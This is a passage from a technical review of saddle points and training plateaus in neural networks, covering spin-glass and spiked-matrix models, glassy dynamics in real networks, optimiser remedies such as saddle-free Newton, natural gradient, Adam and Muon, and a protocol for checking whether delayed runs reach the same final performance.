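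This formula gives the scaling with N, but it overstates the time. Squared components grow at twice the rate of the components themselves, which halves the result. The escape-time formula for a strict saddle also gives the halved value, with curvature −(ρ + 1/ρ − 2) and a starting distance proportional to 1/√N. The t^(3/2) factor shortens the search further, because the competing components grow more slowly than e^(4t). Setting e^(2(ρ+1/ρ)t)/N equal to e^(4t)/(10 t^(3/2)), the value for the semicircle, gives the last column:

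| Signal strength ρ | Dimension N | t* from the scaling formula | Time at which the two contributions are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 10⁴ | 55 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 10⁸ | 111 | 33 |
| 2 | 10⁴ | 18 | 4.6 |
| 2 | 10⁸ | 37 | 12 |

Squaring the dimension doubles the scaling estimate, but at these sizes the actual wait roughly triples.

The denominator ρ + 1/ρ − 2 equals (ρ − 1)²/ρ, so the scaling formula gives long times for weak signals. At ρ = 1.1 the time is 55 times as long as at ρ = 2.

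### The order of limits

At any finite N, almost every start has some component along the top eigenvector, so gradient flow reaches a minimum and the saddles only delay it. But if N goes to infinity while t stays fixed, the 1/N share of the start along that eigenvector vanishes before it can grow. The energy then slowly approaches −1, which is 0.083 above the minimum for ρ = 1.5 and 0.25 above it for ρ = 2. The overlap with the hidden direction stays at zero, so the loss of performance is permanent in this limit.

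Both calculations are correct, but a real run has finite N and finite t, so which one applies depends on whether training continues beyond the search time. For ρ = 2 and a hundred million dimensions, the search time is t = 12, so in this model the permanent loss exists only in the limit of infinite N. In other models the escape time grows exponentially with N, and the infinite-N result is then the realistic one.

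Many theoretical learning curves come from dynamical mean-field theory, which follows one typical weight and replaces the influence of all the others with a random force and a term that depends on the weight's own past. The theory takes N to infinity while holding the training time fixed, so, as Bonnaire and colleagues stress, it cannot describe waiting times that grow with N, even logarithmically. The overlap equations for two-layer networks have the same limitation, so theorists start them with a small non-zero overlap. A theoretical curve that stays on its plateau forever may therefore describe a network that would escape after a time of order ln N.

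For ρ below 1, the order of limits hardly matters. The lowest energy is then −1, and gradient flow approaches it. But the minimum contains almost no information about v, so neither longer training nor a surface without saddles would help recover v.

### The spherical spin glass and its threshold

Replacing the matrix with a random three-dimensional array produces a much rougher surface. In the spherical spin glass the energy is

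E = −Σ J_ijk s_i s_j s_k

where the couplings J_ijk are random and the vector s lies on a sphere of squared radius N. Physicists count its stationary points with the Kac–Rice formula, which integrates over the sphere, picks out the points where the gradient vanishes, and weights each by the size of the Hessian's determinant.

At a typical stationary point, the Hessian's eigenvalues again form a semicircle, which shifts upwards as the energy decreases. Above the threshold energy, part of the semicircle lies below zero, so typical stationary points are saddles with descending directions in a fixed fraction of all dimensions. At the threshold, the semicircle's lower edge touches zero, and below the threshold, typical stationary points are minima.

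For three-way couplings, the formulas of Bonnaire and colleagues put the threshold energy at −1.155 per dimension and the lowest energy at −1.172. The number of minima close to the threshold grows with the dimension N as e^(0.013N), which is about 10^57 for N = 10,000. These minima are the most numerous and the flattest, and gradient descent from a random start approaches them, ending about 1.5% above the lowest energy. Going lower requires crossing barriers, which takes a time exponential in N, so the infinite-N picture applies in practice for this model.

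The approach to the threshold is slow for the same reason as in the noisy matrix. The weights stay near the border between basins, where the Hessian has fewer and fewer negative eigenvalues, and this slows them even without a barrier.

Runs of this kind also show ageing, meaning the system changes more slowly the longer it has been relaxing. One can measure this by letting the run continue for a waiting time t_w and then recording the mean-square displacement, the average squared distance the weights move in a further time t. This displacement depends only on t if the system has settled, but also on t_w if it is ageing. In several solvable models, it depends only on the ratio t/t_w when t is comparable to t_w. In that case, a run that has trained for 10,000 steps needs ten times as many further steps to move a given distance as it did after 1,000. The weights keep moving even though the energy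 has almost stopped falling.

### When threshold minima turn into saddles

A spin glass has no hidden signal to recover. *Who is Afraid of Big Bad Minima?* (Sarao Mannelli, Biroli and colleagues, 2019) studies the spiked matrix-tensor model, which adds one. A hidden vector σ* has to be recovered from a noisy matrix and a noisy higher-order array, both built from σ*. The noise has variance Δ₂ in the matrix and Δ_p in the array, where p is the array's order. The matrix part of the loss pulls towards the signal, and the array part makes the loss surface rough.

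At the threshold minima that are uncorrelated with the signal, the Hessian is a semicircle touching zero plus one extra term in the direction of σ*. This is the noisy-matrix problem again. For p = 3 and Δ_p = 1, the strength that corresponds to ρ is

θ = s / √(2 + s),  with s = 1/Δ₂

When θ exceeds 1, one eigenvalue separates from the semicircle. Because the edge of the semicircle is at zero, this eigenvalue is immediately negative, with the value −√(2 + s)·(θ + 1/θ − 2). The threshold minima are then saddles with one descent direction, which leads towards the signal. The transition at θ = 1 corresponds to s = 2.

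Sarao Mannelli and colleagues solved the infinite-N equations on either side of this value. At s = 1.5 and s = 1.9, the energy settled at the threshold. At s = 2.3 and s = 2.7, it stayed near the threshold for a while, then dropped to the minimum correlated with the signal. The negative eigenvalue is −0.022 at s = 2.3 and −0.105 at s = 2.7, so the escape itself should be about five times as fast with the stronger signal.

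At s = 2.3 the surface still has exponentially many bad minima. They lie below the threshold energy and are more stable than the threshold minima, but gradient flow from a random start does not reach them, because the probability of starting in one of their basins goes to zero as N grows. The bad minima all disappear only at a higher signal strength, between 2.3 and 2.7. The absence of bad minima is therefore sufficient for gradient flow to succeed, but not necessary. This argument relies on high dimension, because with only a few weights a random start has a real chance of landing in a bad basin.

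The failure between s = 1 and s = 2 comes from gradient flow, because another algorithm, approximate message passing, can recover the signal from the same data. In this range the plateau changes the result, at least for training times that do not grow with N.

The threshold s = 2 comes from theoretical physics and has not been rigorously proved. Two separate derivations, one from the stationary points and one from the dynamics, give this value, and it agrees with earlier numerical estimates. Direct simulations with N = 65,535 also closely matched the infinite-N equations.

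Without the matrix, the signal's contribution to the loss starts at third order in the overlap, as for a target with information exponent 3. Then θ is zero, and no fixed signal strength turns the threshold minima into saddles.

### Phase retrieval with a fixed dataset

In one-pass phase retrieval, the student escapes its saddle after a time of order log N. With a fixed dataset of αN examples, the loss surface is rougher and the outcome depends on α. Sarao Mannelli, Biroli and colleagues ran gradient descent on this problem with N = 16,384 in *Complex Dynamics in Simple Neural Networks* (2020). At α = 6, neither the training loss nor the test loss reached zero. At α = 18 and 24, the loss fell to zero quickly. At α = 12, only some runs succeeded, and the loss stayed near one particular value for a long time.

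Training the same student on random labels instead of a teacher's labels gives an independent measurement of the threshold energy, because the loss settles at that value. The runs with a teacher stalled at about the same level.

In a run with N = 2,048 and α = 10, the eigenvalues of the Hessian moved together as a compact group until the training loss reached the threshold energy, at about iteration 1,210. The smallest eigenvalue then separated from the group, and the loss started to fall towards zero. Across many runs, when the loss crossed the threshold, the eigenvector of this eigenvalue had almost no overlap with the teacher at small α and a large overlap at large α.

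Their calculation puts the critical value at α ≈ 13.8, using an approximation from spin-glass theory for how the student's outputs and the labels are distributed at the threshold. But in simulations with N between 32 and 8,192, a large fraction of runs reached zero test error at much smaller α, generally below α ≈ 7. The researchers could not explain the gap.

A later study, *The Role of the Time-Dependent Hessian in High-Dimensional Optimization* (2024), offers a mechanism by calculating, for a different version of the loss, when the Hessian has a descending direction towards the teacher. At the random start, this direction exists above α = 1.13, but at the threshold minima it exists only above α = 6.55 (6.9 in a cruder approximation). Between the two values, the run starts with this direction and loses it as the loss falls. In infinite dimensions the run is then trapped, but in finite dimensions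 it can still succeed if the overlap becomes large enough before the direction disappears.

Here is a rough argument for how this depends on size. The direction exists for a limited time, during which the overlap grows by a factor that does not depend on N. A random start has an overlap of about 1/√N, so success requires growth by a factor of about 100 at N = 10,000 and 10,000 at N = 10⁸. Larger problems should therefore fail at values of α where smaller ones succeed. *Overparametrization bends the landscape* (2025), which studies how extra width affects the signal direction at the start of training, also describes an effective threshold that shifts slowly with the dimension.

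This is the opposite of the noisy matrix model, where finite size let a run succeed even though the infinite-N theory predicted failure however long training continued. In phase retrieval with α between 1.13 and 6.55, finite size helps only if the run uses the early part of training. A student that starts closer to the teacher can therefore reach a different final result, whereas in the earlier models it would only have reached the same result sooner.

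### Noise that holds the weights back

Thermal noise lets small physical systems escape from shallow minima, and we might expect the noise of SGD to do the same. Bonnaire and colleagues give an example in which it does the opposite. A model has to find a hidden vector from noisy arrays of order p and receives a fresh array at each step. While the overlap m with the hidden vector is small,

dm/dt ≈ r m^(p−1) − T m

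where r is the signal strength and T measures the noise. As in one-pass SGD on targets with a high information exponent, the noise shrinks the overlap, because nearly all of the sphere's area lies close to m = 0.

For p = 3, the overlap m grows only if it is above T/r. A random start has m ≈ 1/√N, so the signal has to exceed the noise by a factor of about √N, which is 100 for 10,000 dimensions. With a weaker signal, the overlap shrinks towards zero. Its fluctuations are then only of order 1/√N, and the wait for one large enough to cross the barrier is exponential in N. Bonnaire and colleagues call this an entropic barrier. The run stays near m = 0 even though the loss surface has no minimum there.

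### Do real networks behave like glasses?

Baity-Jesi and colleagues tested the comparison on four networks, which they trained with SGD at a constant learning rate on image datasets (MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100):

- a network with one hidden layer of 10,000 ReLU units,
- a fully connected network with about 90,000 weights,
- a small convolutional network with about 60,000 weights,
- ResNet18, a standard image network with 18 layers.

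They recorded the loss and the mean-square displacement of the weights, and continued most runs long after the network classified every training image correctly.

All four networks went through similar stages. At first the loss stayed roughly constant. It then fell about linearly in the logarithm of time, while the weights aged as in a spin glass. The ageing stopped once the training loss was close to zero. The displacement curves for different waiting times then coincided when divided by the strength of the gradient noise, as they would if the weights were diffusing along a flat valley floor.

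The spherical spin glass never reaches this last stage in any practical time. Its energy stays at the threshold and it keeps ageing. With as many variables as these networks have weights, crossing the barriers would take far longer than any training run. The networks did reach the bottom, so Baity-Jesi and colleagues conclude that barrier crossing plays no part in the networks' slow progress. They attribute the slowing to a growing number of flat directions, which they inferred from the displacement curves and earlier Hessian studies without counting them. The network with 10,000 hidden units supports this inference. Theory suggests that a network of this type has no barriers if it is wide enough, and it slowed down like the others.

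They then cut the hidden layer of that network from 10,000 units to 10 and trained it on CIFAR-10. The loss levelled off well above zero. The displacement curves now had a glass-like intermediate plateau, followed by ageing. The plateau suggests that the weights were trapped in bad minima. Baity-Jesi and colleagues conjecture a sharp transition between an easy phase for over-parameterised networks and a glassy phase for under-parameterised ones. Their evidence for the glassy phase came from a single network. That network may also be too small to fit the data with any setting of its weights, in which case even a perfect optimiser would end with a loss above zero.

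Hertz and Tyrcha (2025), in *Glassy dynamics near the interpolation transition in deep recurrent networks*, studied the boundary between the phases by training recurrent networks, whose layers keep a memory of earlier inputs, to predict the next chord in 80 Bach chorales. At each depth, networks narrower than a critical width w_c could not reach a chosen target loss. For a target of 0.01 bits, w_c was about 110 units per layer with one hidden layer, 64 with two and 36 with five. Just above w_c, training time was proportional to 1/(w − w_c), where w is the width, so a two-layer network with 70 units per layer needs more than four times as long as one with 90. The same pattern appeared with full-batch gradient descent, so SGD noise does not cause it.

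They followed three two-layer networks for much longer. With 30 units, the loss approached a floor of about 0.13 bits, and halving the remaining distance to the floor required training nearly four times as long. With 90 units, the loss approached a value close to zero, and halving the distance required training less than twice as long. The smallest network aged throughout, and its displacement depended only on the ratio t/t_w. The largest aged only until its loss made the final approach to its limiting value. Most of these results come from single runs.

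Networks in both phases go through a slow, ageing stretch of training, so we can't tell from that stretch whether a network will end at a high loss without knowing whether the ageing stops.

*Glassy dynamics in deep neural networks* (Kerr Winter and Janssen, 2025) compares about 10,000 networks with structural glasses such as window glass. The networks had six hidden layers and between 4,830 and 34,522 weights, and were trained to separate even from odd MNIST digits. After an initial period of SGD, training continued with constant artificial noise, which plays the role of temperature.

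The defining property of a glass is that the time the liquid needs to rearrange grows without limit as it approaches the glass transition. In the under-parameterised networks, this time instead grew in inverse proportion to the temperature and then levelled off. There was also no caging, the temporary trapping of particles by their neighbours. But under-parameterised networks and networks with weight decay did age at low temperature. Over-parameterised networks did not, probably because SGD had already taken them to the flat region of near-zero loss before the measurements began.

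They also found the boundary between the phases at about 0.18 weights per training example, or roughly 11,000 weights for the 60,000 images. Adding enough weights to cross it lowered the final training loss from about 10⁻² to about 10⁻¹⁰. Even above the boundary, runs from some random starts still had a much higher loss than others after 7,000 passes through the data.

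## Ways to shorten a plateau

For gradient descent with learning rate η, the escape-time formula gives the length of a plateau near a strict saddle in steps:

steps ≈ (1/(η|λ|)) · ln(r / |x(0)|)

A remedy can make the distance from the saddle grow faster, start training further from the saddle, or change the network so that training no longer passes close to it. Faster growth saves the most time at a strict saddle, whereas the starting distance matters far more at a higher-order one. In networks with squared activations, adding hidden units shortens the plateau by only a few per cent.

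### Larger or less symmetric starting weights

Larger starting weights help most when several layers start small. In Rawal and DeWeese's chain of single weights, the plateau lasts 499,950 time units when four layers start at 0.001, but only 4.6 when two of those four start with ordinary weights. However, large weights can saturate S-shaped units and can change which solution training finds.

Starting with longer weight vectors does not help when symmetric hidden units cause the plateau. West and Saad solved the overlap equations for a student and a teacher with two hidden units each, and measured the time α until the error fell below 10⁻⁸. Multiplying the squared lengths of the initial student vectors by ten increased this time slightly, from 655 to about 669.

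The direction of the vectors matters more. The time fitted 188 − 16.9 ln c, where c is the typical cosine between a student vector and a teacher vector at the start, which gives 266 for c = 0.01 and 305 for c = 0.001. A practitioner cannot raise c without knowing the teacher. The exception is when the teacher's weight vectors differ in length, because student vectors of different lengths are then enough to break the symmetry.

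### Random pushes and chains of saddles

A random push during training resets the starting distance. This matters most when a run has to pass many saddles, and Du and colleagues built a loss on which plain gradient descent does this extremely badly. The core of it has two weights and two saddles. Near the first saddle the loss is

−γx₁² + Lx₂²,  with L > γ > 0

so x₁ grows and x₂ shrinks. Once x₁ is large enough, the run enters the region of the second saddle, where x₂ is the descending direction. By then x₂ is tiny. The longer the run waited at the first saddle, the closer it starts to the second.

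With L = 2.72, γ = 1 and a learning rate of 1/(4L), or 0.092, each step at the first saddle halves x₂ and each step at the second multiplies it by 1.18, so undoing one halving takes about four steps. In general, if the run leaves the first saddle at step T, it leaves the second no earlier than step T(L+γ)/γ. With d weights and d saddles in a row, these factors multiply. For the values above, the run provably takes at least 3.72^(d−1) steps, which is 191 for d = 5, about 136,000 for d = 10 and about 70 billion for d = 20. The loss is smooth, and the starting point is drawn at random from a cube around the origin.

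Perturbed gradient descent is the same algorithm with one extra rule. If the gradient norm is below a threshold and the last push was more than a set number of steps ago, it adds a random vector drawn uniformly from a ball of radius ρ. The component of this push along a given descending direction is typically about ρ/√d. The wait at every saddle is then about

(1/(η|λ|)) · ln(r√d / ρ)

however long the run spent at earlier saddles. With the settings that Du and colleagues simulated, this comes to a few dozen steps per saddle and a few hundred in total for d = 10. In their runs with d = 5 and d = 10, the waits of plain gradient descent grew by a constant factor from one saddle to the next, and those of the perturbed version stayed about the same.

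The general guarantee comes from Jin, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *How to Escape Saddle Points Efficiently*. Let B bound the size of the loss and let the gradient change by at most ℓ times the distance moved. With probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm finds a point with gradient norm at most ε, and almost no negative curvature, within a multiple of

(ℓB/ε²) · log⁴(dℓB/(ε²δ))

steps. The dimension d appears only in the logarithm, whereas earlier guarantees for noisy gradient descent grew as a power of d. *On Nonconvex Optimization for Machine Learning* (2019) extends the result to stochastic gradients, where the number of steps grows as 1/ε⁴ instead of 1/ε².

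Under the theorem, the algorithm could still stop at a higher-order saddle, because such a saddle has almost no negative curvature. The method also adds three settings to tune: the radius, the gradient threshold and the interval between pushes.

Whether ordinary networks need an added push is less clear. Du and colleagues' chain of saddles delays gradient descent because a run's displacement along each later saddle's descending direction shrinks while the run is near the earlier ones. In two-layer linear networks with small starting weights, the weaker directions instead grow from the first step. Noise from training on single examples also keeps a run some distance from a saddle, so an added push only helps if it is larger than that distance.

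Du and colleagues expect plain stochastic gradient descent to also need exponential time in the worst case, unless its noise has a component in every direction. They leave open whether gradient descent is also slow when the minimum lies inside the region where the weights start.

### The learning rate and its limit

A higher learning rate shortens a plateau up to a limit, and in the soft committee machine this limit falls as the network gets wider. More generally, gradient descent becomes unstable along the direction of highest curvature when the learning rate η exceeds 2/λ_max, where λ_max is the largest Hessian eigenvalue.

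If plain gradient descent trained Sahasrabudhe's transformer, with its two curvatures of 2.8 and −0.005, the largest stable learning rate would be 0.71. Even at that rate, the displacement along the negative-curvature direction would need 280 steps to grow by a factor of e and about 1,900 to grow a thousandfold. The ratio of the two curvatures sets this limit, and no single stable learning rate can make the growth faster. The methods below avoid the limit by using different step sizes in different directions.

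### Saddle-free Newton

Newton's method divides the gradient along each Hessian eigenvector by the eigenvalue. This removes the effect of unequal curvatures, but along a descending direction the eigenvalue is negative, so the division reverses the step and the saddle attracts the weights. Dauphin and colleagues divide by the absolute value instead:

θ → θ − η|H|⁻¹∇L

where |H| is the Hessian with every eigenvalue replaced by its absolute value. They derive the rule by asking how far the first-order approximation of the loss can be trusted. The answer is a region in which the second-order term stays small, and |H| defines its shape.

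Near a strict saddle, the displacement now grows by a factor of 1 + η per step, whatever the curvature. At η = 1 it doubles each step, so it grows a thousandfold in 10 steps instead of 1,900. The rule also helps at a higher-order saddle. In the three-weight example with all weights equal to u, the gradient along the descending direction is proportional to u² and the curvature to −2u, so each step multiplies u by about 1.5. Starting from 0.001, the weights reach half the target in about 15 steps, while gradient descent at η = 0.01 takes 99,900. In practice, the method adds a damping constant to |H| for numerical stability, which slows the escape again wherever the curvature is smaller in magnitude than the constant.

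Dauphin and colleagues tested saddle-free Newton on a deep autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input, with seven hidden layers and trained on handwritten digits. Stochastic gradient descent stalled at a mean squared error of 1.0, and switching to saddle-free Newton reduced the error to 0.57, below the previous best of 0.69. A recurrent network that predicted text character by character also stalled and then improved after the switch, whereas a damped Newton method gave little improvement. Saddle-free Newton got past the plateau in both networks, but these results are weaker evidence that a saddle caused it.

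The method takes a lot of computation and memory. The autoencoder runs used the Lanczos method to build a 500-dimensional subspace and took the exact step only inside it. That requires 500 Hessian-vector products and enough memory for 500 vectors, each with one entry per weight. The Lanczos method finds the largest eigenvalues first, so it can miss a descending direction with very weak curvature.

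### Natural gradient

Natural gradient descent measures a step by how much it changes the network's output, not by how far it moves the weights. The update is

θ → θ − ηG⁻¹∇L

where G, the Fisher information matrix, records how strongly the output responds to each combination of weight changes. If two hidden units are nearly identical, pulling them apart barely changes the output. G is then very small in that direction, and dividing by it produces a large step.

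Inoue, Park and Okada, in *On-Line Learning Theory of Soft Committee Machines with Correlated Hidden Units*, calculated the effect for two student and two teacher units. Let κ be the angle between the teacher vectors and ψ the small angle between the student vectors near the saddle. Then

gradient descent: dψ/dα = cψ sin²κ
natural gradient: dψ/dα = 2η tan²(κ/2) / ψ

where c is proportional to the learning rate and depends only weakly on κ. Under gradient descent the student vectors separate more slowly the closer they are. Under natural gradient they separate faster. The reason is that the slope of the loss is proportional to ψ but G is proportional to ψ², so their ratio is 1/ψ. The saddle now repels the student.

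With their settings (η = 0.01 and an assumed noise variance of 0.05), the formulas give these times for the student angle to grow from 0.001 to 0.1:

| Cosine of the teacher angle | Gradient descent | Natural gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 350 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 860 | 1.75 |

The two columns are only roughly comparable, because the same learning rate gives different step sizes in the two methods, but they show that a smaller starting angle lengthens the times for gradient descent and hardly affects those for natural gradient. In the numerical solutions, the plateau of gradient descent grew roughly as 1/κ³ as the teacher units became more alike. Natural gradient had almost no plateau at any teacher angle, provided η was small relative to the initial overlap. Simulations with 1,000 inputs matched these results.

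The condition on η is restrictive. Rattray and Saad, in *Analysis of Natural Gradient Descent for Multilayer Neural Networks*, found that the plateau disappears completely only when the learning rate is so small that the noise from single examples averages out, and such a small rate slows the rest of training. They therefore compared natural gradient descent with ordinary gradient descent, using the best learning-rate schedule for each. Natural gradient was clearly faster, and it had no visible plateau when the student had two units and the teacher one. When the teacher had two or three units, a shorter plateau remained, and its length still grew with the logarithm of the number of inputs.

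The method also needs G, which depends on the input distribution and becomes singular exactly at the saddle. For two-layer networks with few hidden units, inverting G takes on the order of N² operations if the inputs are Gaussian and uncorrelated, with equal variance. Other inputs require approximations. Mizutani and Dreyfus argue that natural gradient can also fail where the curvature is negative, because G contains no information about negative curvature.

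The length of a plateau depends on the learning rule. In *Functional Optimisation of Online Algorithms in Multilayer Neural Networks*, Vicente and Caticha (1997) derived the update that lowers the generalisation error the most with each example. In simulations with 5,000 inputs, it shortened the plateau drastically or removed it. With two student units and one teacher unit, it switched off the surplus unit after about N examples. The update requires the input distribution and the student's overlaps with the teacher, which are not available in practice, so it is more useful as a benchmark than as a training method.

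### Adam

Adam divides the step for each weight by a running estimate of the typical size of that weight's gradient. If the gradients contain no noise, every weight moves by about η per step, however small its gradient is. In the two-weight example with a start of 0.001 and η = 0.01, Adam reaches half the target after about 70 steps, compared with 690 for gradient descent. With three weights, Adam takes about 80 steps and gradient descent about 99,900.

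Gradient noise removes much of this advantage. When the noise in a weight's gradient has standard deviation σ and the true gradient is much smaller, Adam divides by σ and so behaves like gradient descent with learning rate η/σ. Growth near a strict saddle is then exponential again and depends on curvature and starting distance as before. This may be why Sahasrabudhe's transformer, trained with AdamW, stayed on its plateau for thousands of steps.

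Theorists disagree about what this rescaling does near a saddle. The thesis *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* (2025) cites a proof that adaptive methods escape faster because they make the noise equally strong in all directions, including those in which the loss falls. Long, Gu and Xie (2026), in *Dimension-Free Saddle-Point Escape in Muon*, argue that equal noise in very many directions overwhelms the signal. They simulated saddles with matrix dimensions from 256 to 8,192 and negative curvatures from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻². For curvatures of at least 10⁻⁴, AdamW's escape time grew in proportion to the dimension. On flatter saddles, the escape time levelled off at a high value that did not depend on the curvature.

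Their theorem is weaker than the simulations because its lower bound grows only as the square root of the number of weights. It also requires the learning rate to shrink as the dimension grows, so that the noise doesn't carry the weights out of the region near the saddle. A run with a fixed learning rate may behave differently.

### Muon

Muon treats each weight matrix as a whole. It computes the singular value decomposition of the gradient, G = USVᵀ, and replaces every singular value by one:

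W → W − ηUVᵀ

In practice, Muon applies this to a running average of the gradients and approximates the decomposition by applying a polynomial a few times, which takes much less compute. Every direction in the gradient then gets a step of the same size, however weak its signal.

Rhee, Simon and Karkada (2026), in *Muon learns balanced solutions in matrix factorization without slow saddle-to-saddle dynamics*, worked out the consequences for two-layer linear networks without momentum. Once the weights have aligned with the target, each pair of weights follows

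u → u + η,  v → v + η

until its product reaches the target strength s. Growth is linear, not exponential, so a small start costs almost nothing. For weights that start at 0.001 and η = 0.01, the numbers of steps to half the target are:

| Target | Gradient descent | Muon |
|---|---|---|
| Two weights, s = 1 | 691 | 71 |
| Two weights, s = 0.5 | 1,312 | 50 |
| Two weights, s = 0.01 | 46,050 | 7 |
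| Three weights, s = 1 | 99,900 | 79 |

The order of learning reverses because the weakest direction needs the least growth. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) describe the same change: the time to learn a direction of strength s is proportional to √s instead of 1/s. They also extended the analysis to linear attention, where each head multiplies three sets of weights and the saddle at the origin is of higher order. If the weights start aligned with the data, all the heads grow together at a constant rate, and training avoids the saddles that gradient descent passes as it learns one head at a time.

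The linear growth has a drawback at the end of training. Muon's steps do not shrink near the solution, so with a fixed learning rate the weights jump back and forth across it indefinitely. Rhee and colleagues show that halving the learning rate at every step near the solution also halves the distance to it.

Muon can also get stuck near the origin if its steps are too large. If u = −a, v = a and η = 2a, the next step takes the weights to u = a, v = −a, and the one after that takes them back. The same happens from every start within a distance a of these values in each weight, so the trapped starts fill a square, whereas for gradient descent with small steps they lie on a single line. The trap requires u + v to be smaller than one step, which is unlikely when η is much smaller than the starting weights. Rhee and colleagues add that it is also unlikely when the network is much wider than the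 target.

One learning-rate schedule skips the plateau. Its first step equals the size of the starting weights and aligns the two layers with each other. The second step is very large and aligns them with the target, and the learning rate then halves at every step. A 25 × 25 problem starting from weights of size 0.0001 converged within 16 steps. The schedule works only if the network is at least as wide as the target, and it was presented as a proof of concept.

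Long and colleagues studied Muon with noisy gradients, which is closer to practice. In the simulations where AdamW's escape time grew with dimension, Muon's stayed constant, or fell when the structured part of the gradient was strong. In a matrix factorisation task that began with only two active directions, Muon activated many more within 20 steps, whereas AdamW added them gradually. The theory assumes that the noise has no very large outliers, which is often untrue in language model training. Muon's escape time can also still depend on dimension if the signal weakens in larger networks.

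They also compared the two optimisers while training a language model with 160 million weights for 10,000 steps. Muon reached a lower loss, and at the end of training the loss varied about a hundred times less along the main gradient direction of the one weight matrix they examined. This is consistent with their theory. But they did not measure the Hessian's lowest eigenvalue, so the comparison does not show that either run was near a saddle. None of these studies tested Muon on the soft committee machine. Muon can also change what the network finally learns, because it does not learn the parts of a task in the same order as gradient descent.

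### Trainable biases

A bias is a constant that a hidden unit subtracts from its input before applying the activation function. Biases give the hidden units another way to differ, and the practitioner can choose their starting values. West and Saad compared two students, each with two hidden units that started almost perfectly symmetric (overlaps of 10⁻¹² or less). The student without biases spent most of its training on the plateau. The other student had adjustable biases that started at 0 and 0.5, with teacher biases of 0.1 and −0.1, and it left the symmetric state almost at once.

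The student's biases shorten the plateau only if they start at different values. When both started at zero, the run was almost the same as without biases. The plateau shortened in proportion to the logarithm of the difference between the starting biases, as the escape-time formula predicts for the starting distance from the saddle.

When all the teacher's biases are equal, a student whose biases start too far apart can settle permanently in a state where its two weight vectors are almost the same and its biases have opposite signs. For a teacher with zero biases and a student with one bias starting at zero, West and Saad's fit puts the critical value of the other bias, above which this happens, at about 0.69 when the initial cosine is 0.01 and at 0.40 when it is 10⁻¹². The student was no longer attracted to this state once the teacher's two biases were more than about 0.17 either side of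 zero. The range of safe starting biases shrinks in larger networks. Small, unequal starting biases are therefore a sensible choice when the task is unknown.

### Skip connections

A skip connection adds a layer's input to its output, so the layer computes x + f(x) instead of f(x). *Skip Connections Eliminate Singularities* (Orhan and Pitkow, 2017) argues that this speeds up the training of deep networks partly by removing three situations that slow learning: a unit whose weights are all zero, two units with the same incoming weights, and units that are linear combinations of others. According to a 2024 survey, *Development of Skip Connection in Deep Neural Networks for Computer Vision*, a unit with zero weights still passes on the signal from its skip connection, and two units with identical trainable weights still receive different skip inputs, so they do not become copies of each other.

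In the three-weight example, adding skip connections makes the network multiply its input by (1+u)(1+v)(1+z), so small weights give an output close to the input. Suppose the target is to double the input. The origin, u = v = z = 0, is then no longer a stationary point of the loss. The product gets halfway from 1 to 2 at t = 0.17, however small the starting weights are. Without skip connections, weights that start at 0.001 need until t = 500 to bring the product to 1.

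However, the saddle has moved to the point where all three weights equal −1. If the target is to reverse the sign of the input, the product has to pass through zero, and three equal weights converge to the saddle and stay there. Skip connections therefore help when the function each layer has to learn is close to the identity. Orhan and Pitkow's evidence is about training deep networks in general, so it supports the mechanism but doesn't give a plateau length.

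### Scaling and whitening the inputs

Whitening makes the inputs uncorrelated and gives them equal variance. A simpler step is to multiply all of them by a constant c. For the first layer, this has the same effect as multiplying the learning rate by c² and the starting weights by c. Yoshida and Okada measured a mean input variance of 0.112 for MNIST. Choosing c = 3 would raise it to about one, which is equivalent to multiplying the first layer's learning rate by nine and its starting weights by three.

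With S-shaped units, halving the input variance lengthens the plateau eightfold. Rescaling the inputs removes a factor of two, which comes from the smaller gradients. The remaining factor of four arises because the teacher's units receive weaker signals and are nearly linear, a property of the task that rescaling does not change.

Full whitening has weaker support as a way to shorten a plateau. It makes the variances equal, whereas unequal variances shortened the plateau in Yoshida and Okada's calculations. Whitening should speed up the end of training, and it reduces the computation needed to invert the Fisher matrix, but neither benefit shortens the plateau of plain gradient descent.

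### Which remedy for which diagnosis

For each kind of saddle that the diagnostic checks can identify, the table lists the remedies supported by a proof, a calculation or an experiment.

| Diagnosis | Remedies with support | Kind of support | Main risk or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict saddle | A higher learning rate; a push, ideally along the lowest eigenvector; saddle-free Newton; Muon | Escape-time formula; proof by Jin and colleagues; autoencoder runs by Dauphin and colleagues; theory and simulations by Rhee and colleagues | Divergence; many Hessian products; Muon needs a falling learning rate |
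| Higher-order saddle | Ordinary starting weights in all but two layers; skip connections; Muon; for one-pass training, smoothing the loss or reusing examples | Rawal and DeWeese's escape law; the three-weight calculation; theory for linear attention by Dragutinović and colleagues; proofs for high information exponents | Random pushes have no guarantee here; larger weights can change the solution |
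| Symmetric hidden units | Natural gradient with a small learning rate; small, unequal starting biases; a higher learning rate | Overlap equations and simulations by Inoue and colleagues, Rattray and Saad, and West and Saad | The Fisher matrix is costly; widely spread biases can trap the student; longer weight vectors do not help |

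## How to test whether the final performance is unchanged

The claim that a saddle only delays training can mean that a delayed run reaches the same training loss, the same generalisation error, or the same solution as an undelayed one. These three outcomes are not equivalent, because two networks can fit every training example equally well and still give different outputs on new inputs, and two networks can compute the same function with different weights.

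### The runs to compare

One slow run and one fast run prove little, because waiting times and end points both vary with the random start. A sounder comparison takes four steps:

1. Pick at least three initialisation scales, from one with a long plateau to one with almost none, and train several random starts at each.
2. Keep the learning rate constant until all the runs have left their plateaus. Under a schedule tied to the step number, a run that escapes late makes its final descent at a lower learning rate than the others, which muddles the comparison.
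3. For each run, note the escape time as the moment when the loss first falls below half its plateau value, and plot the loss against the time since then.
4. Give every run the same time after its escape, long enough for the loss to stop falling, and compare the end points.

If the saddle only delays learning, the shifted curves coincide from the escape onwards, as they do in the two-weight example.

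Each curve needs its own shift, because averaging ten unshifted runs turns their abrupt drops into one gentle slope. The exact threshold matters less. Sahasrabudhe also used half the plateau loss, and moving the threshold between 30% and 70% of that loss changed the fitted exponent relating waiting time to dataset size by less than 0.1.

The number of random starts limits what the test can rule out. If a fraction q of all starts ends in a bad minimum, as in the polynomial networks whose output signs cannot change, then the probability that n runs are all good is (1 − q)^n. Five good runs rule out, at the 95% level, only failure rates above 45%. Ruling out a 10% failure rate takes 29 good runs. The result also holds only for the network size tested, since some of the glass models trap a run permanently only as N grows.

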